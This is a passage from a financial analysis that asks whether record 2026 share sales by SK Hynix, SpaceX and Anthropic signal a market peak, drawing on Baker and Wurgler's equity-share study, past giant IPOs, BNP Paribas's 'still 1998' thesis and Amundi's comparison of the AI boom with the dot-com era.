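If companies sell $20 billion of shares and $80 billion of bonds, the equity share is 0.20, close to the average of 0.21. The fraction helps separate companies' preference for selling shares from a general need for money.

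The market did much worse after years with a high equity share:

| Equity share | Market return the next year, after inflation | Same, with every company given equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of years (below 0.14) | 14% | 27% |
| Highest quarter of years (above 0.27) | −6% | −8% |

Across all 70 years, when the equity share was 0.11 higher, the market's return the following year tended to be about 7.4 percentage points lower. Baker and Wurgler found an effect of similar size in both halves of the period. The effect lasted two years.

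Baker and Wurgler considered whether the pattern could arise even if investors priced shares correctly. When companies sell more shares and less debt, they become less risky, so shareholders should expect a lower return. But new issues are so small compared with existing shares and debt that this should lower returns by only about 0.28 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the drop they found. It is also hard to see why well-informed investors would hold shares they expected to lose money on. Baker and Wurgler concluded that managers sell shares when the whole market is too expensive.

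Later critics argued that much of this apparent skill could be an illusion, known as pseudo market timing. Suppose companies sell shares whenever the market reaches a new high, and the market rises from 100 to 110, 120 and 130 before falling to 90. All the sales will have come shortly before the fall, even though no manager predicted it. If the market had instead risen to 200, companies would have kept selling, and the earlier sales would not look well timed.

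Baker and Wurgler checked for a statistical bias related to this problem, and correcting for it changed their estimate only from −7.42 to −7.34. The result also holds for 1946 to 1997 alone, so it doesn't depend on the crash of 1929. Still, 70 yearly observations contain only a few major peaks, and a handful of unlucky episodes can strongly influence the average.

Even if managers have this skill, the signal is too weak to time a sale of shares. The equity share accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the next year's market return. With an average return of −6% after the years with the heaviest share sales, the market would still rise after nearly two in five of them, because annual returns vary so much. The data are also yearly, so they can't show whether a peak came in June, July or November.

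### Famous sales near market peaks

Investors who see giant offerings as a warning usually cite past cases, and the closest to SK Hynix is Infineon, a German chipmaker whose largest business was memory. Infineon began trading on 13 March 2000, one trading day after the Nasdaq Composite reached its dot-com peak. The offering was worth about €6 billion at €35 a share, and most of the shares in it were sold by Infineon's parent company, Siemens. The share price doubled on the first day but had fallen below €10 by the autumn of 2002.

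Two famous cases date from 2007. The American private equity firm Blackstone raised about $4.1 billion in June, less than four months before US shares peaked, and its own shares had lost more than 80% by early 2009. The oil company PetroChina raised about $9 billion in Shanghai and began trading there on 5 November, three weeks after the Shanghai index peaked. The index fell about 70% over the next year.

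*The $75B Bell*, an anonymous essay on record IPOs, adds two examples from the United States. AT&T Wireless raised $10.6 billion in April 2000, six weeks after the Nasdaq's peak, and the index then lost roughly 70% in two years. Visa raised $17.9 billion in March 2008, five months after the S&P 500 had peaked. Shares then rose for two months before the worst of the financial crisis, so an investor who recognized the danger could still have sold too early.

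Large share sales take months to prepare, so a company that hires banks and writes its prospectus while prices are rising can easily end up selling after they have started to fall. SK Hynix's board approved the maximum size of its sale on 24 June, two days after KOSPI's record close.

Like SK Hynix, the commodity trader and miner Glencore sold shares when the prices of its products were very high. It raised about $10 billion in London in May 2011, at 530 pence a share, shortly after commodity prices had peaked. The shares lost more than 80% by September 2015 and took over ten years to return to the issue price, but the US stock market rose by about half in the five years after the sale. SK Hynix's sale could similarly turn out to have come near the top for memory chips without marking a peak in AI stocks.

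These examples are weaker evidence than they appear, because people remember them for what happened next. They also fit only a loose definition of "near the top", since they range from almost four months before the peak to five months after it. Four S&P 500 peaks since 1990 were followed by bear markets, in 2000, 2007, 2020 and 2022. If any date within six months of one of these peaks counts, a randomly chosen date since 1990 has about a one in nine chance of qualifying. The proportion for share sales should be higher even if sellers have no foresight, since companies prefer to sell when prices have been rising.

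### Choosing the sales by size

A fairer test chooses the sales by a fixed rule and only then looks at what the market did. In May 2026 Michael Hartnett, Bank of America's chief investment strategist, took the ten largest IPOs up to that time and measured how a share index from each company's home market performed afterwards. *SpaceX And Anthropic Plan To Go Public* (2026) reproduced his figures:

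| Company | Date | Raised, $ billion | Index | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | Dec 2019 | 26 | Saudi Arabia | −8% | +10% |
| Alibaba | Sep 2014 | 22 | Shanghai | +51% | +38% |
| SoftBank | Dec 2018 | 21 | Japan | −2% | +10% |
| NTT | Oct 1998 | 18 | Japan | +17% | +23% |
| Visa | Mar 2008 | 18 | S&P 500 | −6% | −43% |
| AIA | Oct 2010 | 18 | Hong Kong | −1% | −22% |
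| Enel | Nov 1999 | 17 | Euro area | +36% | +26% |
| Facebook | May 2012 | 16 | S&P 500 | +5% | +25% |
| General Motors | Nov 2010 | 16 | S&P 500 | +13% | +7% |
| ICBC | Oct 2006 | 14 | Shanghai | +102% | +237% |

Eight of the ten indexes were higher a year later. US shares rise in about three years out of four, so this is close to the expected result if giant listings did not affect the market. Ten cases are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

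One-year returns can also hide a peak. Enel, an Italian electricity company, listed in November 1999, and the European index was 26% higher a year later. But European shares had reached their dot-com peak in March 2000, about four months after the sale. Hartnett's figures therefore show a gain after a sale that someone looking for market tops would count as a correct signal.

Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, is the usual example of a huge listing that did not mark a market top. It listed in New York, where the market was roughly flat over the following year and did not enter a bear market until 2020. The Shanghai index more than doubled in the nine months after the sale and then lost 37% in the next three, but Alibaba's shares did not trade there.

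The Chinese bank ICBC listed a year before the 2007 peak in Shanghai. An investor who sold Chinese shares when it listed missed a gain of 237%, though the 2008 crash wiped out nearly all of it. Saudi Aramco's sale came two months before share prices fell worldwide in early 2020. The pandemic caused that fall, so Aramco could not have timed its sale to precede it.

The investment bank Canaccord Genuity chose a slightly different group, seven of the largest IPOs worldwide since 2008. According to the June 2026 news story *SpaceX top?*, the bank found that the Nasdaq gained an average of 10.9% in the year after each sale, and concluded that large IPOs don't hold the market back. But the S&P 500 gained an average of only 1.1%, well below a normal year. One of the seven, the electric vehicle maker Rivian, raised about $12 billion and began trading on 10 November 2021, nine days before the Nasdaq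 peaked. The index had lost about a third by the end of 2022.

The companies themselves did worse than the market. Canaccord's seven lost an average of 4.2% in their first year, or about 27% without the chip designer Arm, which gained 132%. Among 14 of the largest IPOs, only Arm's shares were above their first-day closing price a year later (22V Research, 2026). The typical IPO of any size is down about 26% from its first-day close after three years (Fortune, 2026).

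Popular new shares often jump when trading begins, which makes it harder to earn a good return from the first-day close. Investors who bought SK Hynix's ADRs at their first close faced a similar risk because the ADRs traded at a premium to the Seoul shares. But most of the companies in these studies were new to the stock market, whereas SK Hynix had traded for decades and had large profits.

### The giant offerings of 2026

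In any earlier year, SK Hynix's $26.5 billion sale would have rivalled the largest IPO in history, but in 2026 two other sales were much larger. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after the banks that arranged the sale used their option to sell more shares. Reuters' *Factbox-Elon Musk's SpaceX kicks off mega IPO wave with $75 billion haul* (2026) reported that investors expected a wave of huge listings to follow. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, raised $81.3 billion in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

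The rest of the market for new shares was less exceptional. Patel (2026), in *Upcoming and Recent IPOs in 2026*, cites Renaissance Capital's count of 114 US IPOs that raised $147.6 billion by mid-October, compared with $44 billion in all of 2025. Patel lists SpaceX and SK Hynix as the year's two largest to that point. Together they raised $101.5 billion, so if the count includes both, the other 112 companies raised about $46 billion.

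Companies worldwide had raised $227.3 billion in 836 IPOs by early October, according to figures from the accounting firm PwC in Investment Week's *Global IPO proceeds hit five-year high with 836 listings* (2026). That was the most since 2021. In July, the US research firm Bespoke called it a record period for traditional IPOs, even without SpaceX. Its comparison excludes blank-check companies, which raise money before finding a business to buy and which had swelled the 2021 total. A bear market followed that boom in 2022.

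Some investors were already worried in June. Zhang (2026) reported in *How the AI trade is stirring dotcom-era jitters across global markets* that fund managers saw new listings arriving as quickly as they had before the declines of 2000 and 2008. Seven of Bank of America's ten warning signs of a bear market were present, about the average before earlier ones.

Goldman Sachs strategists were calmer. A week before SpaceX's listing, they named heavy share issuance, disappointing growth and tighter monetary policy among the conditions that had accompanied the ends of similar bull markets. They thought none of these yet applied but all were getting closer. "Speculative mania is a poor timing indicator," they wrote in the report that *SpaceX top?* quoted. SpaceX, SK Hynix and Anthropic then sold more than $190 billion of shares in just over five months, so it is hard to argue that issuance remained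 low.

The equity share was probably not high, though, because companies were also borrowing heavily. Bespoke noted that debt sales for the AI boom were helping to lift banks' profits. American companies have sold well over $1 trillion of bonds a year in the 2020s. If they sold $1.5 trillion in 2026, they would have to sell about $555 billion of shares to push the equity share above 0.27. That is nearly four times what US IPOs had raised by mid-October. Seasoned offerings also count, but they would have to be very large to make up the difference.

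This doesn't rule out a peak. Baker and Wurgler found the same combination in the 1990s, when share sales reached record levels but debt sales grew even faster, which kept the equity share low. Their study was published in 2000, the year the dot-com boom ended. Bond markets have grown a great deal since the early part of their sample, so the old thresholds may no longer mean the same thing.

SK Hynix's offering stands out among the giant offerings of 2026 more for the company's business than for its size. SpaceX's and Anthropic's sales were each about three times as large. SpaceX's took place closer to the June peak in chip shares, and Anthropic's came more than four months after SK Hynix's. Buyers still paid more than Anthropic's proposed price range, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened 34% above the issue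 price before giving up much of the gain. If the July sale had used up investors' money for AI shares, Anthropic could not have raised three times as much in November. By then, however, OpenAI and several other companies expected to list had mostly postponed their listings until 2027.

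## BNP Paribas's argument that it was still 1998

João Torres, a strategist at BNP Paribas, thought that AI shares had some features of a bubble but that the boom probably had further to run. He argued this in "The Bubble Playbook: It's still 1998", a note to the bank's clients dated 10 July 2026, the day SK Hynix's ADRs began trading. The only public account of the note is a report by the financial blog ZeroHedge, so outsiders know its wording and figures only second-hand.

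Torres argued that technological breakthroughs can produce industrial bubbles. The term usually refers to a boom in which investors put too much money into a technology that works. Many lose money, but the railways, cables or factories they paid for remain. Glynn and Hegarty (2025), who manage funds at BNP Paribas's asset-management arm, give an example from the internet boom in *Artificial intelligence*. Companies invested an estimated $500 billion in fiber-optic and wireless networks in the five years after 1996, but only 2% of the long-distance capacity was in use in 2002.

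Torres saw similarities between AI and such a bubble but did not think they were extreme yet. He also thought share sales were following their late-1990s path. Roth Capital had asked whether a sale as large as SK Hynix's marked the top. Share sales in the 1990s grew for years before the market peaked, so if Torres's comparison holds, a huge sale could just as well come in the middle of a boom.

How closely share sales in 2026 matched those of the 1990s depends on whether one counts companies or dollars. Glynn and Hegarty report that an average of 183 technology companies a year went public in the United States from 1991 to 2000, and 370 in 1999 alone. By mid-October 2026, only 114 companies from all industries had gone public that year, though they raised a great deal of money because a few were very large. The typical technology company that listed in 1999 was worth 43 times its annual sales.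 If 2026 was following the same path, the rush of small, expensive companies was still to come.

### The Bubble Indicator

Torres supported his view with BNP Paribas's Bubble Indicator, which he put at the 84th percentile of its past values. About one in six earlier readings had been at least as high, so the reading was high but not rare.

The 84th-percentile reading meant that the score was higher than about 84% of past readings, not that a crash had an 84% chance of happening. It also doesn't show how far the score was from its record. Suppose 84 out of 100 past readings were below 50 and the highest was 200. A new reading of 50 would be at the 84th percentile but would have to quadruple to match the record. If the highest past reading were 55, the new reading would be at the same percentile but would have to rise only 10%.

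BNP Paribas has not published the indicator's inputs and weights, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. The choice of inputs could matter a great deal for a company like SK Hynix, whose stock would have rated as cheap on forward price-earnings ratios but extreme on the past year's price gains.

The bank thought that at about the 85th percentile, shares could still gain in the near term, but it expected softer returns over the next six to twelve months. Both expectations can be right. A boom often continues for a while after shares become expensive, because rising prices attract buyers who are afraid of missing out and fund managers who sell too early can lose clients. Over a longer period the high starting price matters more, because companies have to do better than investors already expect. Softer returns could still be positive, such as 3% a year if shares usually return 8%.

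Forecasts of this kind usually come from averaging what shares did after similar readings, and the number of readings can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Thirty years of monthly data contain 360 readings, 54 of them above the 85th percentile. But a market that is expensive in May is usually still expensive in June. If all 54 readings came from three booms, the forecast would rest on three cases, and one unusual boom could change the average considerably.

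### From the Russian default to the dot-com crash

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, rose strongly before the 1998 crisis. O'Reilly's *The Tech Wreck (2000–2003)* gives gains of 39.9% in 1995, 22.7% in 1996 and 21.6% in 1997. The index closed above 2,000 for the first time on 16 July 1998, having doubled in almost exactly three years.

The trouble began outside the technology industry, with a financial crisis that spread through Southeast Asia in 1997. In August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped payments on its debt, and investors around the world moved their money into assets that were safer and easier to sell. Fleming and Liu explain in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* that this shift nearly destroyed one of the most admired American hedge funds.

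Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had two Nobel laureates on its team and had earned more than 40% in both 1995 and 1996. It bet that small price gaps between similar securities would close, much as a trader in July 2026 could bet on SK Hynix's ADR premium disappearing. Because the gaps were small, LTCM borrowed heavily to make the bets worthwhile. At the end of 1997 it had about $30 of debt for every $1 of its own capital, so a 1% loss on the resulting $31 of investments would take 31 cents of that dollar.

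When investors fled to safety, almost all the gaps widened. LTCM lost 44% of its value in August alone. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, feared that the fund's many trading partners would all sell at once and drag down other markets. It brought them together, and 14 banks and brokers agreed on 23 September to put in $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve lent no money itself.

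The rescue didn't stop the fall in share prices. The Los Angeles Times' *Stocks Give Back Much of Greenspan Rally* reported that the Nasdaq lost 2.3% the next day. It kept falling until early October, when it was 30% below its July peak, according to the same newspaper's *Nasdaq in Nose Dive as New Wave of Selling Hits Net Stocks*.

The Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times between late September and mid-November 1998. Goldman Sachs, in its history of the dot-com bubble, links the cuts to the abundant money that then flowed into technology shares. By 9 December the Nasdaq was higher than it had been in July. It rose 86% in 1999, despite losing 11.3% between mid-July and early August.

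| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Value of $100 invested on 16 July 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 1998 | 2,001 | $100 |
| 24 September 1998, the day after LTCM's rescue | 1,720 | $86 |
| Early October 1998 | about 1,420 | $71 |
| 9 December 1998 | 2,050 | $102 |
| 16 July 1999 | 2,864 | $143 |
| 10 March 2000, the peak | 5,049 | $252 |
| 9 October 2002, the low | 1,114 | $56 |

The index rose about 3.5-fold in the 17 months from its October 1998 low to its peak, and most of that gain came near the end. It took 329 trading days to go from 2,000 to 3,000, then 38 to reach 4,000 and 49 more to reach 5,000.

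The Nasdaq fell 78% during the collapse, which lasted two and a half years. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 44% over the same period, according to AP's *Nasdaq reaches for dot com peak* (2013). At its lowest, the Nasdaq was below its level in the panic of October 1998 and about where it had been in February 1996. It did not close above its 2000 peak until April 2015.

### What the analogy predicts

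If the market in July 2026 was where it had been in July 1998, investors should have expected a sharp fall, then new highs, then a much larger fall. Torres therefore disagreed with people who thought AI shares had already peaked. He did not dispute that a bubble was forming, and the comparison implied that most of the boom's gains would eventually disappear.

The analogy was encouraging only for investors who planned to sell. Someone who bought the Nasdaq in mid-July 1998 lost 44% by holding until October 2002, but would have made a profit by selling at any time in 1999 or 2000, even far from the peak. Selling in January 1999, however, meant missing a rise in which the index more than doubled.

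The analogy doesn't fit the Bubble Indicator's forecast very well. After mid-July 1998 the Nasdaq fell about 30% in less than three months, but a year later it was up 43%. BNP Paribas expected roughly the reverse, with gains possible soon and softer returns over six to twelve months.

Spring 1998 is a better match for the forecast. Compared with its level on 21 April that year, the Nasdaq was up 5% by mid-July, down 25% by early October and up 39% by late April 1999. The forecast may draw on several booms and on a broader index than the Nasdaq, so it does not strictly contradict the comparison with 1998. But clients would have prepared for a dull year if they trusted the indicator and a volatile one if they took 1998 as a guide.

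### Other views inside BNP Paribas

Torres's colleagues disagreed about how far along the boom was in 2026. De Franco (2026), who runs share portfolios based on statistical models at the bank's asset-management arm, made the most detailed comparison that spring in *Parallels between the dotcom era and today's AI surge*. He plotted the S&P 500 from January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, on top of the same index from January 1996 and found the two paths strikingly similar. The index's price-earnings ratio had also climbed in much the same way, to about 25, compared with a long-run average of about 15.

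On de Franco's chart, July 2026 corresponds to July 1999, eight months before the dot-com peak. He thought it would be risky to rule out a crash but did not predict one, and wrote that whether investors were living through 1996 or 2000 was "anyone's guess".

De Franco also challenged the common argument that the AI boom is safer because its leading companies make large profits. Profits per share at S&P 500 companies grew at least as fast in the years after January 1996 as after January 2023. Large profits also did not protect people who bought at the peak. Microsoft was already highly profitable in March 2000, but its shares returned only 1.3% a year from then until the end of 2014, while US government bonds returned 5.2%.

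Glynn and Hegarty had been more optimistic in October 2025, when they published "Not a bubble… yet". They acknowledged the risk of building too many data centers and disliked deals in which chip suppliers invest in their own customers, but valuations well below those of 2000 and the small number of new listings reassured them. They noted that the largest cloud companies had so far paid for their AI spending from the cash their businesses generated, whereas the companies that built the 1990s networks relied mainly on debt.

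Two of these reassurances had weakened by July 2026. SpaceX and SK Hynix had sold more than $100 billion of shares in a month, and the hyperscalers were spending more than their businesses brought in. According to Bloomingbit's *It's different from the dot-com era*, the bank's speakers had argued at a New York briefing on the outlook for 2026 that AI companies were investing their own cash rather than borrowing. But in February 2026 Chris Iggo, a chief investment officer at the bank's asset manager, pointed out in *View from the Markets* that cash flow no longer covered all of technology companies' capital spending. He still thought the bull market was intact.

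BNP Paribas Asset Management's *Beyond the bubble debate*, published in March within weeks of de Franco's warning, nevertheless repeated that AI shares had "yet to enter genuine bubble territory", partly because the cloud companies could generate positive free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending). BNP Paribas's *The AI value gap* reported that speakers at the bank's 2025 client conference had also been divided. One saw "fragile balloons" rather than a bubble, and another called AI a "good bubble" that would leave something useful behind.

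### The warning from the bond market

BNP Paribas's bond strategists changed their minds most clearly. In September 2025 the bank estimated that investors in US corporate bonds had received about $74 billion more in interest and repayments than companies had raised by selling new bonds (Bloomberg Law, *Traders Turn to Derivatives Amid a Debt Shortfall*, 2025). When investors have more money than there are bonds to buy, companies can borrow cheaply.

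A year later, the same team expected companies to sell too many bonds. TNW's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market* reports that Viktor Hjort, the bank's head of credit strategy, and his colleagues expected hyperscalers to sell about $400 billion of bonds in 2027, which would help end a years-long rally in corporate bonds.

Hjort's team expected credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with safer borrowers, to widen only slightly by the end of 2026, by seven basis points in dollars and six in euros. Seven basis points, or 0.07 percentage points, would add $700,000 a year to the interest on $1 billion of new debt, which a hyperscaler could easily afford.

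Spreads then moved faster than the team expected. European spreads widened by 11 basis points in October alone, according to Hedgeweek's *AI debt surge threatens European credit markets as bond issuance accelerates*, which summarizes a Reuters report. *从美国到欧洲，AI融资热下暗藏“债券过剩”风险* (冯, 2026) reported that by November Hjort was calling the situation a bond glut in which companies and governments competed for the same money.

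This is relevant to Torres's comparison because the shock of 1998 also came through the bond market. If AI companies had trouble borrowing, that could cause the first sharp fall that the analogy predicts. But Russia's default had nothing to do with internet companies, whose prospects were much the same after the crisis as before it, whereas a drop in lending to AI companies would directly reduce SK Hynix's orders.

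The recovery might also be harder to repeat. It came after the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, which was fairly easy when inflation was low and the US budget had just moved into surplus. De Franco noted that inflation was more stubborn in 2026 and that the US deficit was above 5% of GDP. In his August column, Iggo wrote that ten-year US government bonds yielded 4.7% and that corporate bond sales were heading for a record year. He thought renewed inflation could force central banks to raise rates, and that markets "might be due a correction".

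Others at BNP Paribas Asset Management (2026) were less worried about rates. They argued in August that technology shares often fall when rates rise but tend to recover quickly once investors adjust, because technology companies' profits grow faster than those of other companies. That supports Torres's expectation of new highs, provided profits keep growing.

### The bank's interests

BNP Paribas stood to gain from a longer boom. Pamela Hegarty leads the asset manager's Disruptive Technology strategy, which invests in technology shares. *Beyond the bubble debate* ends with an invitation to learn more about the strategy. Investors who believed that AI was already a bubble would be less likely to put money into it.

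The bank also earns fees when companies sell shares. In June Ygal el Harrar, who runs its share sales for technology companies, welcomed the giant American listings and predicted that they would encourage European companies to follow. "Liquidity attracts liquidity," he said in an interview quoted by TNW's *BNP Paribas says the $3.6 trillion US tech IPO pipeline will pull* (2026). Torres's view that share sales were still on their late-1990s path suited this business because it implied many more sales to come.

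BNP Paribas also lent to AI companies. In March 2026 it was one of seven banks that lent the French AI developer Mistral $830 million for a data center with 13,800 Nvidia chips. The average share was about $119 million, a small amount for one of Europe's largest banks, so the loan is unlikely to have influenced the research.

These interests are a reason to discount the bank's most optimistic claims, but they don't explain everything its staff published. A bank that only wanted to promote AI shares would be unlikely to compare them to a boom that ended in a 78% fall. Hjort's warning was also awkward for a business that arranges bond sales, and it reversed a more optimistic position. As recently as April, BNP Paribas Asset Management's *AI's growing influence on fixed income markets* (2026) had told bond investors that betting against the AI revolution could be risky.

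### Choosing the date

Comparisons between two booms depend heavily on which dates one matches. De Franco opened his article with the launch of Windows 95 in August 1995 and compared it to the arrival of widely available AI, but his charts begin in January 1996. Small differences of this kind move the predicted peak by months:

| Dates matched | July 2026 corresponds to | The peak of March 2000 corresponds to |
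|---|---|---|
| 1998 and 2026 | July 1998 | March 2028 |
| Launches of Windows 95 and ChatGPT | April 1999 | June 2027 |
| January 1996 and January 2023 | July 1999 | March 2027 |

After July 1998, the Nasdaq fell 30%, then rose to 2.5 times its July level at the peak. After July 1999, it fell at least 11%, then rose to 76% above its July level at the peak. An investor who thought the current market resembled July 1998 would make quite different decisions about how much to own and when to sell than one who thought it resembled July 1999.

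A comparison to 1998 needs to specify the part of the year. The research firm Continuum Economics also preferred 1998 to 2000 as a comparison, but its paper *The Endpoint Problem* compares the market to late 1998, when the sharp fall was already over. An investor in the middle of 1998 would have done well to sell and buy back in October, but by the end of the year it was better to hold.

Similar charts don't show which date is right. De Franco set both versions of the S&P 500 to 100 at the start, and any two indexes that climb fairly steadily for three years will look alike when drawn this way. Many such climbs did not end in a crash. The resemblance would be stronger evidence if someone had chosen the starting dates by a rule, such as the first year technology investment passed a certain share of the economy, before seeing how well the lines matched.

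### One past case, and what could have proved it wrong

The sequence that Torres's title refers to comes from a single boom, and not every bubble has to include a sharp fall and recovery. American shares rose from the mid-1920s to September 1929 without any interruption as large as the one in 1998. The fall and recovery in 1998 depended on a Russian default, a hedge fund with too much debt and a central bank that was free to cut rates. If Russia had not defaulted, the Nasdaq might have peaked at a different time or level.

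The analogy is also hard to refute, because it allows for both rising and falling prices. A fall of 30% after July 2026 would have fitted 1998 and 2000 equally well, so investors could not have told from its size which year the market was repeating. The Nasdaq lost 34% in the five weeks after its peak in March 2000, then recovered part of the loss that summer before collapsing.

The 1998 and 2000 declines differed in how long the index took to pass its old high, which was less than five months after the July 1998 peak and 15 years after the March 2000 peak. If AI shares had fallen sharply in 2026 and stayed below their old highs for several years, "still 1998" would have been wrong and the top would already have passed. A new high, such as the one the Nasdaq set in October 2026, is weaker evidence in Torres's favor, since share indexes reach new highs in most years even without a bubble.

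The prediction of a final crash could also be wrong. If AI companies' profits caught up with their share prices, the market could rise for years and then level off, and the comparison with the dot-com boom would have been mistaken from the start. In the slowest of the three timetables, the market peaks in March 2028 and bottoms in October 2030, so an AI boom that lasted into 2031 without a major collapse would be strong evidence against the prediction.

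An index can also pass its old high while some of its companies stay below theirs. Torres could therefore have been right about the market even if memory shares never returned to their June prices.

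## How far 2026 resembles the late 1990s

Investors cannot tell from price charts alone whether the AI boom in July 2026 was closer to 1998 or to 2000, but the two years differed in other measurable ways. Technology, media and telecom (TMT) companies grew from 30% of the S&P 500's value at the end of 1998 to 45% at the end of February 2000. Over the same period, investors came to pay much more for each dollar of these companies' profit, and the Federal Reserve went from cutting interest rates to raising them.

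*AI Boom or Bubble?* (Defend, Lepetit and Roncalli, 2026), an April working paper from the French asset manager Amundi, compares the two booms on several such measures. It concludes that the AI boom of 2023 to 2025 was not a speculative bubble.

### How Amundi picked out the AI shares

The S&P 500 has no official AI sector, and a list of well-known names would miss companies that depend on AI spending without selling AI. Defend and colleagues therefore let share prices decide most of the membership. They started with companies that had a clear AI business in computing equipment, data or applications, 26 of them in December 2025. They put equal amounts into each and removed the part of the return that came from the market as a whole. What remained was the AI factor:

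AI factor = return on the AI companies − (their usual sensitivity to the market × the market's return)

Suppose these companies usually move 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market rises 1% and they rise 2.5%, the AI factor is 1%.

The paper then measured how closely each S&P 500 company's shares had recently moved with this factor. Every month, companies above a set threshold went into the AI portfolio, weighted by market value, and the others formed a comparison portfolio. A maker of power equipment could qualify if its shares rose and fell with those of the AI companies. For the 1990s, the paper used the index's TMT companies.

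The monthly selection makes the AI portfolio unstable. Its share of the S&P 500 fell from 38.2% to 27.7% between September and December 2025, even though it had one more company and the US market rose, almost certainly because at least one giant company dropped below the threshold. A difference of a few percentage points between the two booms therefore means little.

### Similar gains, different paths

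Measured by share gains over the previous three years, 2026 resembles 2000. The AI portfolio gained 267.3% from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, close to the gain of about 255% in TMT shares from 1997 to 1999. The rest of the S&P 500 gained 55.2% from 2023 to 2025.

How closely the two periods match depends on the starting date. AI shares lost 48.3% in 2022, so much of their later gain was a recovery. Someone who put $100 into the AI portfolio at the end of 2021 had about $190 four years later. TMT shares rose 22.6% in 1996, and $100 invested in them at the end of 1995 became about $436 by the end of 1999.

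The pattern of gains also differed. AI shares rose by less each year, gaining 87.7% in 2023, 55.8% in 2024 and 25.5% in 2025, and then lost 8.9% in the first quarter of 2026. TMT shares rose 36.3% in 1997 and then made larger gains of 65.1% in 1998 and 57.9% in 1999.

Defend and colleagues also compared the whole S&P 500 in the two periods. Its path from 2023 to 2025 resembled its path from 1995 to 1997, although it gained about 40 percentage points less, so by this comparison 2026 corresponds to 1998. The paper therefore gives two late-1990s dates, one based on AI shares and the other on the index that contains them.

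The paper describes the AI rally as less driven by momentum than the dot-com boom because AI shares reversed direction more often, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between one day's return and the return two weeks later was −4.7% for AI shares and 6.8% for TMT shares. Over three years, or about 750 trading days, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 7% in either direction.

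### Valuations, profits and concentration

Most of Amundi's other measures put AI shares nearer to 1998 than to 1999:

| Measure | TMT, 1998 | TMT, 1999 | AI portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ÷ past year's profit, average | 30.5 | 43.7 | 34.2 (2025) |
| Price ÷ next year's expected profit, average | 24.6 | 34.5 | 27.4 (2025) |
| Share of the S&P 500's value, end of period | 29.7% | 41.1% | 31.4% (March 2026) |
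| Share of the S&P 500's gain | 49.7% | 82.1% | 57.3% (2025) |
| Debt ÷ capital, end of period | 27.0% | 22.0% | 24.6% (March 2026) |
| Capital expenditure ÷ assets, end of period | 7.9% | 6.4% | 8.6% (March 2026) |

AI shares accounted for 47.7% of the index's gain over the three years to 2025, compared with 49% for technology, media and telecom shares between the start of 1997 and the Nasdaq's peak in March 2000.

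The valuations were at similar levels but moved in opposite directions. The average ratio of price to past profit for TMT shares doubled from 21.4 in 1997 to 43.7 in 1999. For AI shares, it fell from 40.4 in 2023 to 34.2 in 2025 because profits grew faster than prices.

By a rough calculation, profits grew much faster at AI companies than they had at TMT companies. TMT shares rose about 2.4-fold between mid-1997 and mid-1999, assuming prices climbed evenly within each year. Their price-earnings ratio doubled, so their profits grew by only about a fifth. AI shares also rose about 2.4-fold between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but their ratio fell by 15%, so their profits nearly tripled. Changes in the AI portfolio's membership distort the estimate but are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

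De Franco at BNP Paribas found that profits grew at least as fast in the 1990s, but he looked at the whole S&P 500. Both findings can be true if companies outside technology did better in the 1990s than in the 2020s.

Defend and colleagues then tested whether valuations had been feeding on themselves. They estimated a number, φ, that links each price-earnings ratio to the one before it:

ratio now = constant + φ × previous ratio + random change

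An unusual rise fades if φ is below 1 and grows, as in a bubble, if φ is above 1. The paper estimates φ at 1.078 for TMT shares, so a rise of 10 points becomes 10.8 in the next period and 11.6 in the one after. For AI shares, φ was 0.991 on past profits and 0.995 on expected profits. The TMT result only just passed the paper's threshold for statistical significance on past profits, at 2.453 against 2.438, but was clearer on expected profits.

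The test can miss bubbles. It did not produce a significant result for the whole S&P 500 from 1997 to 1999, even though TMT companies made up 41% of the index by the end of that period. It also cannot detect a bubble in profits, because profits inflated by a temporary shortage keep the ratio low.

Amundi's main concern was concentration. At the end of March 2026, about 31% of an S&P 500 index fund was in AI shares, spread over 48 companies. If those shares halved in value and nothing else moved, the fund would lose nearly 16%. Defend and colleagues advised investors to worry less about when a bubble might pop and more about limiting such a loss, by capping their largest holdings, rebalancing regularly and hedging. The Korean market was far more concentrated, with two companies making up about 60% of the KOSPI in late June.

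The paper named three possible signs of a turn towards real speculation: fewer shares taking part in the market's rise, heavier share sales, and valuations climbing again. SpaceX and SK Hynix sold more than $100 billion of shares within three months of its publication. The paper's data stop on 31 March, before the KOSPI rose more than 60% in the two months to early June, so they may make July 2026 look calmer than it was.

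### The case for 1999

On 3 June, two days before the sell-off that followed Broadcom's results, Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management argued that 2026 looked like 1999, based on his doubts about profits. He thought the clearest sign of a bubble was the surge in profit forecasts that investors used to justify high prices (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999'*).

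Lamont calculated that since 1985 analysts had predicted average profit growth of about 13% a year for S&P 500 companies, while actual growth had been about 7%. A company that earns $100 million would earn $184 million after five years of 13% growth, but only $140 million, or 24% less, after five years of 7% growth.

Lamont drew on research by the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer, who found that investors project strong recent growth too far into the future. He expected shareholders to be disappointed over the next five years, as they had been after the dot-com boom.

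His average gap covers four decades, including many years without a bubble, so it cannot by itself distinguish 1999 from other years. The warning applies when forecasts are also unusually high, as Lamont believed they were. The warning weakens Amundi's finding on expected profits but not its finding on past profits, which doesn't depend on forecasts. But investors who pay 34 times last year's profit are still counting on fast growth for many years.

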